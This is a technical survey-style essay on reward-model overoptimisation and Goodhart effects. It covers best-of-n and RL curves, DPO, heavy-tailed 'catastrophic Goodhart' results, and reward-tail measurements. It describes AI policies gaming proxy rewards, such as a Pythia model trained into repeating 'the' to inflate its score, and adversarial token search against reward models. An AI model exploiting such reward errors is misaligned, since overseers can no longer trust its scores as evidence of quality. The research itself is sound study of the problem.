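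### How a search gets its direction

So far the optimiser has used the proxy's exact gradient. A search with access to the network's internals can calculate it, as the one-step attack on image classifiers does.

Best-of-n has no such access and uses the scores only to choose among random candidates. *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (Mind, 2017) compares it to evolution in the space of inputs and contrasts it with the gradient-following that usually produces adversarial examples. The two methods can differ greatly in power. The table below uses the same two gradients at right angles, now spread over 10,000 inputs. Each random candidate is a step of length 0.1.

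| Search | Average gain in score | Average gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 16 random steps | 0.018 | 0.0002 |
| Best of 1,000 random steps | 0.033 | 0.0003 |
| One gradient step | 1.005 | 0.010 |

The gradient step raises the proxy score a hundred times as much as a typical random step that happens to go uphill, the same √n advantage as in the linear classifier. But sampling does not reduce the share of the gain that is error, which on average is still 99% for best-of-16. The error is small only because the whole gain is small.

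The search can gain as much score as the single gradient step if it keeps the best of 16 random steps, starts again from there, and does this 57 times, using about 900 evaluations of the proxy. It ends up about 0.76 from the start, because most of each random step is perpendicular to the gradient. A distance limit of 0.1 would stop this search early but allow the gradient step.

Some errors have no slope leading to them and occupy a region so small that random draws almost always miss it. Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 10 million random points. Yet its learned boundary was an ellipsoid with most axes too short or too long, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side. With no errors in 10 million draws, the error rate is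 probably below 3 in 10 million. If so, a best-of-1,000 search would have at most a 0.03% chance of drawing even one error.

Sampling can also go wrong when errors are common enough to be sampled. Mind points out that if the quality people care about has an upper limit but the noise in its measurement does not, then with enough data points the most promising ones will be those with the most noise. This effect depends on the number of draws and does not require a gradient.

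Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a chatbot against a reward model, combines sampling with repetition. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In its simplest form, the program changes the chatbot's parameters θ in proportion to

average over answers y drawn from π of reward(y) × ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in θ that makes answer y more probable. The formula uses the reward model's scores but not its gradient. The chatbot's next answers come from the adjusted policy, so a habit that raises the score a little becomes more common, and later answers can build on it.

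For example, suppose that three harmless habits each appear in 1% of the base policy's answers, independently of one another. An answer with all three is badly overrated, but has a probability of only one in a million. Suppose also that each habit slightly raises the score by itself, and that training multiplies its odds by 128. After training, each habit appears in 56% of answers, and all three appear together in 18%. The KL divergence from the base policy is about 5.7 nats, the same as for best-of-850. But best-of-850 can make an answer at most 850 times as likely as before, so it would produce the overrated combination in less than 0.1% of cases.

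This works only if each habit raises the score on its own. If only the full combination does, training has no signal to reinforce until the chatbot produces that combination by chance, and 100,000 samples from the base policy would have about a 10% chance of including it. One such sample may then be enough, because training can make that answer more common. At least one ordinary training run has found an error in a language-model judge without anyone directing it there.

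### Systems that could avoid their own errors

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues against applying the habits of computer security to AI training. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope expects a training method that produces good values 99% of the time to keep doing so, since gradient descent does not change in response to the method. He accepts that users can write clever prompts that make ChatGPT break its rules, but ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts.

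Pope's 99% refers to how often a training method succeeds, and a reward model that is right about 99% of answers offers much less protection. If it rates the other 1% above all the rest, best-of-100 selects an overrated answer 63% of the time. Choosing by score then has much the same effect as an attack, even though nobody tailored the answers to the reward model. Pope advises developers to avoid rewarding bad actions, but admits that this is hard when they learn the reward function from data and don't know its exact shape.

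Pope's argument is stronger for a system after training. He observes that extreme pain or hunger could make any person act badly, and that people with good values try to avoid such situations. He thinks what matters is whether an AI system steers towards or away from inputs that would break its values, and he expects a system that steers away to be much easier to build than one with no weaknesses.

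A program that generates thousands of plans and carries out the one with the highest estimated value is doing best-of-n on its own estimates, so it will tend to choose plans that it overrates. A system that can predict its own misjudgements could avoid some of them, much as a person who overspends when hungry can eat before shopping. It would then have no reason to search for the plan it overrates most.

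This protection covers only what the system itself considers a mistake. A commenter on Davis's essay notes that an AI may see a plan as a brilliant solution while its programmer sees an exploited flaw. If training has given a system the goal v + e, pursuing e is not an error by the system's own standards, however carefully it checks its reasoning. Steering away from errors therefore helps most when training has produced roughly the right goal, but a learned proxy may have guided that training.

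FAR AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the risk of a proxy being exploited depends on how it is used. It considers "helper" models, which developers use to train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the goal of the optimisation. The risk also grows with the main system's ability and computing resources. FAR AI subjectively rates the overall risk as high for learning from a reward model and low to medium for imitation learning, where the system copies examples. Tools that only inspect a finished model also get a low-to-medium rating, but the risk would rise if developers added the tool's verdict to the reward.

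## Reward models under increasing pressure: true quality rises, then falls

Researchers need many human judgements to find out whether a chatbot's answers really improve as its reward-model score rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its score for any answer as that answer's true value.

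This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold score in each pair as better. The answers came from versions of GPT-3 that had already learned to follow instructions, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters. The team kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

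Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call the decline in gold score overoptimisation. The initial rise is the main evidence that a small optimisation budget helps.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. They set the average gold score of the base policy to zero, so that R is the gain in true value. For best-of-n they found

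R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and its predictions held.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, which is a KL of α²/4β². (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain disappears altogether at d = α/β. The same steps work for reinforcement learning:

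| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | α²/4β² | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the peak KL | about 7.4 times the peak KL |

True quality therefore starts to fall long before it drops below the base policy's. If a best-of-n curve peaked at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, the average answer would stay better than the base policy's until 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Most of the gain also comes early, with 53% of the maximum reached at a tenth of the peak's KL and 75% at a quarter.

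The coefficient α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart, the part of the proxy's gain that is only error. The coefficient β sets how strongly the gold curve bends downwards. They attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and apply this to answers that are already too long. The experiment did not measure what caused the curves, but normally distributed error alone could not have made the gold score fall.

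Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods, so their curves bent down later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter chatbot gained less from optimisation than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL.

OpenAI's companion blog post also reports that best-of-4, which uses only 0.6 nats, significantly increased human judges' preference for answers from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browses the web. In tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

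### The first fraction of a nat

The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small budgets, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but the formulas they tried with a finite starting slope fit and extrapolated worse.

The problem appears when Gao and colleagues use the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run. If developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stretches and collect fresh judgements for each, the predicted gain increases by βd·log k. The formula therefore predicts unlimited improvement as the stretches get shorter. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down below some minimum distance, which they did not determine.

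The best-of-n formula has a finite slope at the start, but a fitted curve with a positive α takes it for granted that the first step helps. An exact formula shows when it does. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at position u in the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true value under best-of-n as

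V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Going from one draw to two changes this by

V(2) − V(1) = ∫₀¹ (2u − 1)·Q(u) du

which is twice the covariance between an answer's rank and its true value. The second draw helps on average exactly when the proxy tends to rank better answers higher. Developers train reward models to do just that, so an initial rise is what one should expect.

Similar arithmetic explains the square root of KL. For small budgets, the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights answers exponentially by score, raises the true value by approximately

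ρσ√(2·KL)

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true value, and σ is the standard deviation of the true value, both under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.5, a budget of 0.1 nats buys about 0.22 standard deviations.

This is a reason for optimism about small budgets, but it depends on how the search uses them. Best-of-n and the ideal policy both reweight the whole range of base answers by score, so the proxy's overall correlation with true quality determines whether quality rises or falls at first. A different policy with the same KL could put its extra probability on the proxy's worst mistakes, and true quality could then fall despite a positive correlation.

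### What a nat buys

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas the KL of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores early on, but later reached a higher gold peak.

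Part of the difference arises because best-of-n achieves high scores with unusually little KL divergence from the base policy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated that its answer beats one from the base policy with probability n/(n + 1), or 94% for best-of-16, as judged by the score used for selection. No policy with the same KL can improve on this win rate by as much as one percentage point, so other methods can at best roughly match best-of-n, and some of their KL may come from changes that don't raise the score.

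A policy's KL divergence from the base policy can easily rise with little change in the quality of its answers, a point OpenAI's post makes with the phrase "not all nats are equal". Suppose a chatbot starts every answer with a greeting that the base policy used once in a hundred answers, and otherwise writes as before. Its KL is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, the same as for best-of-270, but its answers are hardly better or worse.

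Gao and colleagues note that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could substantially change a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, though it gives regular trends within one method. They didn't search for such perturbations. Both of their methods pursued a higher average score, so the experiment doesn't show what the worst policy at the same KL would do. They also doubt that their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

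Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the same argument about KL to training, selection and prompt changes. In one production system Wahi cites, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on an automated judge's check of the reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The score was inflated, but there was no evidence that true quality fell.

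In Gao and colleagues' experiment, penalising KL during training raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it worked much like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Developers also have to estimate KL from samples, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found large differences in answer length that the estimate did not reflect.

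### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model. DPO uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It trains the chatbot to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring each answer's probability against its value before DPO training.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs in these algorithms. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven strengths of KL control. They approximated true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and Gao and colleagues'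 formula for reinforcement learning described it well. With loose KL control, quality usually peaked after the first quarter of the training data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, whereas the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

These methods have no separate proxy to exploit, but many different policies can fit their training data equally well. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the base policy, and raters prefer each in half the comparisons. The training loss is lowest whenever the trained policy keeps A and B equally likely, even if it gives almost all its probability to a third answer that nobody has rated. In a small artificial example, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

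They also measured how well an answer's length predicted the change in its probability. Length was a stronger predictor in smaller models and, at every model size, under smaller KL budgets. They hypothesise that a limited budget makes a model rely more on simple features. If so, a tight KL limit could favour one of the crudest errors in the preference data, even while average quality is still rising.

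### How much optimisation the data can support

A proxy that has learned from more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw this tendency but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

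They derive this from a simple model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The KL budget K limits the gain to σ√(2K), as in Mroueh's theorem.

The data sets another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. They carry no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than to choose the best of these. Together the two limits give

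gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. When M and K are large, the result falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the data limit slowly. If every response is relevant (p = 1), the limit is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, an increase of only 37% for 500 times as much data.

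A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, enough for best-of-n up to about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n and checked how this peak depended on M.

For the smallest proxy, the predicted √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while √M accounted for 80.3% and M for 57.1%. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when the team reweighted the answers exponentially by score instead of using best-of-n. The team did not train a chatbot with reinforcement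 learning or use human labels.

The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the model behind it. The model assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they were skewed for four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. Its independence assumption is stronger, since it means that learning about one answer reveals nothing about a similar one. If that were literally true, the proxies would have no useful information about the new answers in the test. The model uses p as a rough substitute for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

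Aouad and colleagues advise developers to increase the KL budget in line with log M, because going further risks overoptimisation. Their theorem limits how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't establish that risk. In its near-optimal example, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so optimising it further never lowers the expected true value. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a real proxy is harmless below the recommended budget. The advice is more useful as an estimate of where further optimisation stops helping.

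### What the averages hide

All these curves average over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. Gao and colleagues show which answers best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Draws n | KL (nats) | Subject of the selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
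| 3 | 0.4 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.4 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 2.4 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 3.6 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | 9.3 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but best-of-30, with one extra nat of optimisation, selected a wrong one. The proxy score never fell, so it did not reveal the decline. The gold model is also fallible, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, this kind of experiment counts that error as a true gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between reward models may limit how well their results transfer to real settings.

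The KL in these experiments is also an average over prompts. Suppose a policy changes its answers on 1% of prompts, by 20 nats each. Its average KL is 0.2 nats, about the same as best-of-2. If quality on those prompts dropped by two standard deviations, average quality would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations.

Even average true quality need not rise first. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes for its curve under best-of-n: it can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout. They present a theorem that the curve can turn at most once. That is too strong. Gui, Shao and colleagues show only that the curve can't turn more often than Q(u), the average true quality at proxy quantile u, and it can turn twice. Suppose a proxy ranks wrong answers in the bottom 30%, right ones from there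 to 90%, wrong ones up to 99.9%, and right ones at the very top. The selected answer is then correct 60% of the time with one draw, 72% with two, about 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000.

Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for early failures in public data with checkable answers, so they did not need a gold model. They paired 13 reward models with each of five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 pairs, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming.

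With Eurus-RM-7B, one of the six reward models, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. Three others reduced correctness below the base policy's even at best-of-2, which is only 0.19 nats of optimisation. By n = 32, or 2.5 nats, the shortfall was 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B is far larger than the others, so size alone did not prevent the loss.

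Such failures look uncommon in ordinary use. In a separate test on mathematics problems, four reward models that saw both the question and the answer showed no statistically clear decline up to 256 draws. But an average over all tasks would have hidden the failures on code. Gui, Shao and colleagues chose a limit on n using half of the data and tested it on the other half. The limit raised correctness by 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. Choosing it required knowing which answers were correct, which could not be determined from the proxy's scores.

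## When a small KL divergence permits an unlimited proxy score

In the overoptimisation experiments, a higher proxy score always cost more KL. For light-tailed scores, Mroueh's limit of σ√(2·KL) makes this a rule. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what can happen when the tails are heavy. They write the proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the proxy's error. If U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, they prove, some policy has an average score as high as anyone likes and a KL as close to zero as anyone likes.

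They call a tail heavy if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. This includes tails that shrink like x⁻² but excludes normal and exponential tails.

### Raising the chance of a very large score

The proof constructs the policy using a high score threshold t, with scores shifted so that the base policy's average is zero. The new policy gives answers that score above t a total probability of c/t, where c is any fixed number, and scales down the probabilities of all other answers to make room. This moves a probability of nearly c/t to answers that score above t, so the average score rises by at least about c.

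To find the cost, let F̄(t) be the base probability of a score above t. Then

KL = (c/t)·log[(c/t)/F̄(t)] + (1 − c/t)·log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t))]

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is less than (c/t)·log[1/F̄(t)], so the KL divergence depends on how fast the logarithm grows relative to t. With a tail of t⁻², the logarithm is 2 log t, which grows far more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero. With an exponential tail of e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm is t, so the divergence is about c. With a normal tail, the logarithm is about t²/2, so the divergence grows without limit.

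The table uses c = 10:

| Threshold t | New chance of a score above t | KL with a t⁻² tail (nats) | Density ratio above t, same tail | KL with an exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 1,000 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10,000,000 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by about 10 with the exponential tail and about 20 with the t⁻² tail, where scores above t average 2t. With the t⁻² tail, the gain can also grow with t. If the policy raises the chance of a score above t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, then at t = 10¹⁰ the average score rises by about 200, with a KL divergence of less than a millionth of a nat.

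The construction also works for a chatbot, because the reward depends only on the finished text. It multiplies the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's score, and the resulting distribution determines the new next-word probabilities. Answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original chatbots equals the KL divergence between their score distributions.

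KL misses the change because hardly any of the new policy's answers have a large density ratio. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead. Its version of order α, for α above 1, is

(1/(α − 1)) · log of the average, over answers y drawn from π, of [π(y)/π₀(y)]^(α−1)

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as its order approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio at very high orders. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the average proxy score for tails such as exp(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. The theorem doesn't cover power laws, which have even heavier tails, but the t⁻² example shows how the Rényi and KL divergences differ. Its order-2 Rényi divergence is about log(1 + c²), or 4.6 nats, in every row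 of the table.

### An inflated score at the base level of quality

Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a result in which optimisation produces an enormous proxy score but a true value no better than the base policy's. The theorem shows score inflation, but it doesn't prove that optimisation makes the true value worse.

True value stays near the base level because their second theorem, like Mroueh's, limits how far a small KL divergence can raise the average of a light-tailed quantity. If true value is normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can move the average by at most about 0.15 standard deviations, up or down. This protects against harm only if the lower tail is also light, because the first theorem applies equally to rare disasters whose severity is heavy-tailed.

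The theorem also doesn't show whether training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed KL penalty, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might allow real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, training can adjust the quality of ordinary answers, how often the chatbot exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are.

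Suppose that errors have the t⁻² tail and the chatbot exploits them in 1% of its answers. Moving 0.1 nats of the budget from the exploits to ordinary quality could improve quality by at most 0.45 standard deviations, but would divide the score from the exploits by about 150. Once the score from the exploits is large, the chatbot gets the highest total score by using almost none of the budget to improve quality.

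Kwa and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small chatbot, Pythia 1B. They took an ordinary reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They set a KL target of 0.5 and trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later they consisted largely of that word, and the proxy score passed a billion. The experiment shows that training can find such a policy when the heavy tail has been added deliberately. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this outcome.

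### Light-tailed errors, and errors independent of quality

The optimistic half of the paper assumes that the error is light-tailed and statistically independent of true value. Under these assumptions, if true value has no upper limit, the ideal policy's average true value grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty (the fourth theorem).

The reason is that the ideal policy's weighting factor, exp(U/β), equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, and true value improves exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. (Strictly, the tails have to be lighter than exponential, or no ideal policy exists once β is small enough.)

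Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a search that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the error is normal with standard deviation 1. An answer with a true value of 1 needs an error above 9 to pass, while an answer worth 0 needs an error above 10, so the better answer is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. High scores are therefore strong evidence of quality. If the probability of an error above x instead falls as x⁻², the better answer is only 1.23 times as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 1,000 the factor is 1.002. High scores are then almost no evidence of quality, and the average true value of accepted answers returns to the base level.

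In best-of-n simulations with up to 65,536 draws, true value usually rose at first even when the error was heavy-tailed, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 draws, or a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats. The only exception was the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, with which selection never helped noticeably. Best-of-n can't reproduce the low-divergence construction above, because its density ratio never exceeds n.

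El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of goal and error in more detail. They keep the top fraction of candidates by proxy score and follow the goal as that fraction shrinks:

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the independent error | Average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
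| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises to a plateau |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then sinks back to the base average |
| Power law with the heavier tail | Power law | Keeps rising |

For example, with an exponential error averaging 0.1, the plateau is at 0.9, compared with a base average of 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when the proxy and the goal become uncorrelated among the remaining candidates, and "strong" when the correlation turns negative. The correlation turns negative with power-law errors because an error that must exceed some minimum tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that minimum. Candidates with poor true value need the largest errors to qualify, so they tend to overshoot the most and get the highest scores.

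They suggest that for such errors it can be counter-productive to keep less than a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. For a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is about half, a budget of only 0.7 nats. For 0.99, it is 14%, or 1.9 nats. But the rule can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the decline begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

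Readers can easily misread "strong" as implying a true loss, meaning that the average goal value falls below the base level. If the error is independent of the goal, a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given threshold. Selecting candidates above a threshold therefore can't cause a true loss, however heavy the error's tail. The same holds for best-of-n and any other policy that reweights answers by an increasing function of their score. With these methods, an independent error can waste the optimisation, but a true loss requires an error that depends on quality.

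### Errors that are larger for worse answers

The optimistic theorems can fail when the proxy's error depends on true value, even if every tail is light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except for mediocre answers (true value between −1 and 1), where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. But an extremely high score almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error, so the average true value of the selected answers falls back toward zero as selection becomes stricter.

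If a proxy's errors are largest for bad answers, strong selection on it eventually gives worse answers than random choice. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove this for normal errors whose spread varies with true value. As n grows, the quality of the answer chosen by best-of-n approaches the quality at which the errors are widest. In one simulation, true value fell by 1.9 standard deviations between its peak and n = 512, ending below the level of random choice. One of the proxies that led to a decline in true value still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

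In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail grows heavier as the goal gets worse. The average goal among the selected candidates then falls towards minus infinity. But a heavier tail isn't always worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the goal and the error are dependent, the goal can't be negative, and optimisation drives it to zero. In that example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

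For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive a rough turning point. Let right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and let wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w but a wider spread σ_w. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

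n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this is about 7 draws, or 1.1 nats. If the larger standard deviation is only 1.25, it is about 3,000 draws. Beyond this point the chance of selecting a right answer eventually falls to zero. True loss is therefore possible even with light tails, and it can occur at a small budget if the standard deviations differ enough.

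Kwa and colleagues think dependence also explains the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, and light-tailed errors could not have made the gold score fall if they were independent. They allow for other explanations, such as heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models or heavy tails that their search missed.

### The search for heavy tails in reward models

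Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), the Pythia model's scores were roughly normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. On 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. The second test matters more because a KL budget limits how far outputs can depart from what a chatbot would write.

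Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for sequences that do. Their search method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradient to choose promising swaps. It is a faster version of a method for finding strings that make chatbots break their rules. After 1,000 rounds on sequences of 133 tokens, the best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama gives that sequence a log probability of −1,339.70.

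Now consider a policy that outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL is approximately α·log(α/q), where α is 0.01 and q is the sequence's base probability:

KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

gain in score ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026

The paper prints a wrong sign in each formula, but its totals are correct. At a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, best-of-n could choose among 1.7 million answers. Kwa and colleagues note that selecting ordinary answers by score would gain far more.

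This result favours KL budgets. The base probability of the sequence is about 10⁻⁵⁸², as if Llama had a 1 in 24,000 chance of choosing each token, so producing it even occasionally adds a lot to the KL divergence. To raise the average score by 1 within a budget of 0.1 nats, a sequence this unlikely would need a score of about 13,000. A limit on pixel distance has no comparable effect, because it does not depend on how improbable the altered image is.

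But the search selected only for high scores, not for plausible text. An overrated answer with a base probability of one in a million would add about 0.08 nats of KL divergence if the policy produced it 1% of the time, less than a hundredth as much. Policies can also reach improbable text when KL control is loose. For example, reinforcement learning has found gibberish that some reward models score highly.

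Newer measurements also point mostly to light tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails closely followed a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution was irregular. Two examples can't establish a general rule, and 5,000 samples are too few to directly measure events as rare as one in a million.

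Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such estimates go wrong. He measured the tail of a toxicity classifier's scores on text from four language models. The usual shape parameter is zero for an exponential-type tail and positive for a heavy one. His first estimates ran from 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate a very heavy tail, but the classifier's scores are probabilities and can't exceed 1. When he converted them to log odds, which have no upper limit, and used a higher threshold, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. In a separate pilot, an apparent difference of 0.28 between two conditions with 2,000 prompts shrank to 0.009 with 30,000. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted the standard tail distribution nor checked whether their estimates were stable.

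The conversion to log odds keeps the answers in the same order, so best-of-n selects the same ones before and after it. A tail that depends on the scale of the scores therefore can't determine whether best-of-n will fail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts its selection method to an estimated tail for each prompt. It measures how rewards cluster near the top of a range from 0 to 1, so a heavy tail in that sense can't produce an unlimited score.

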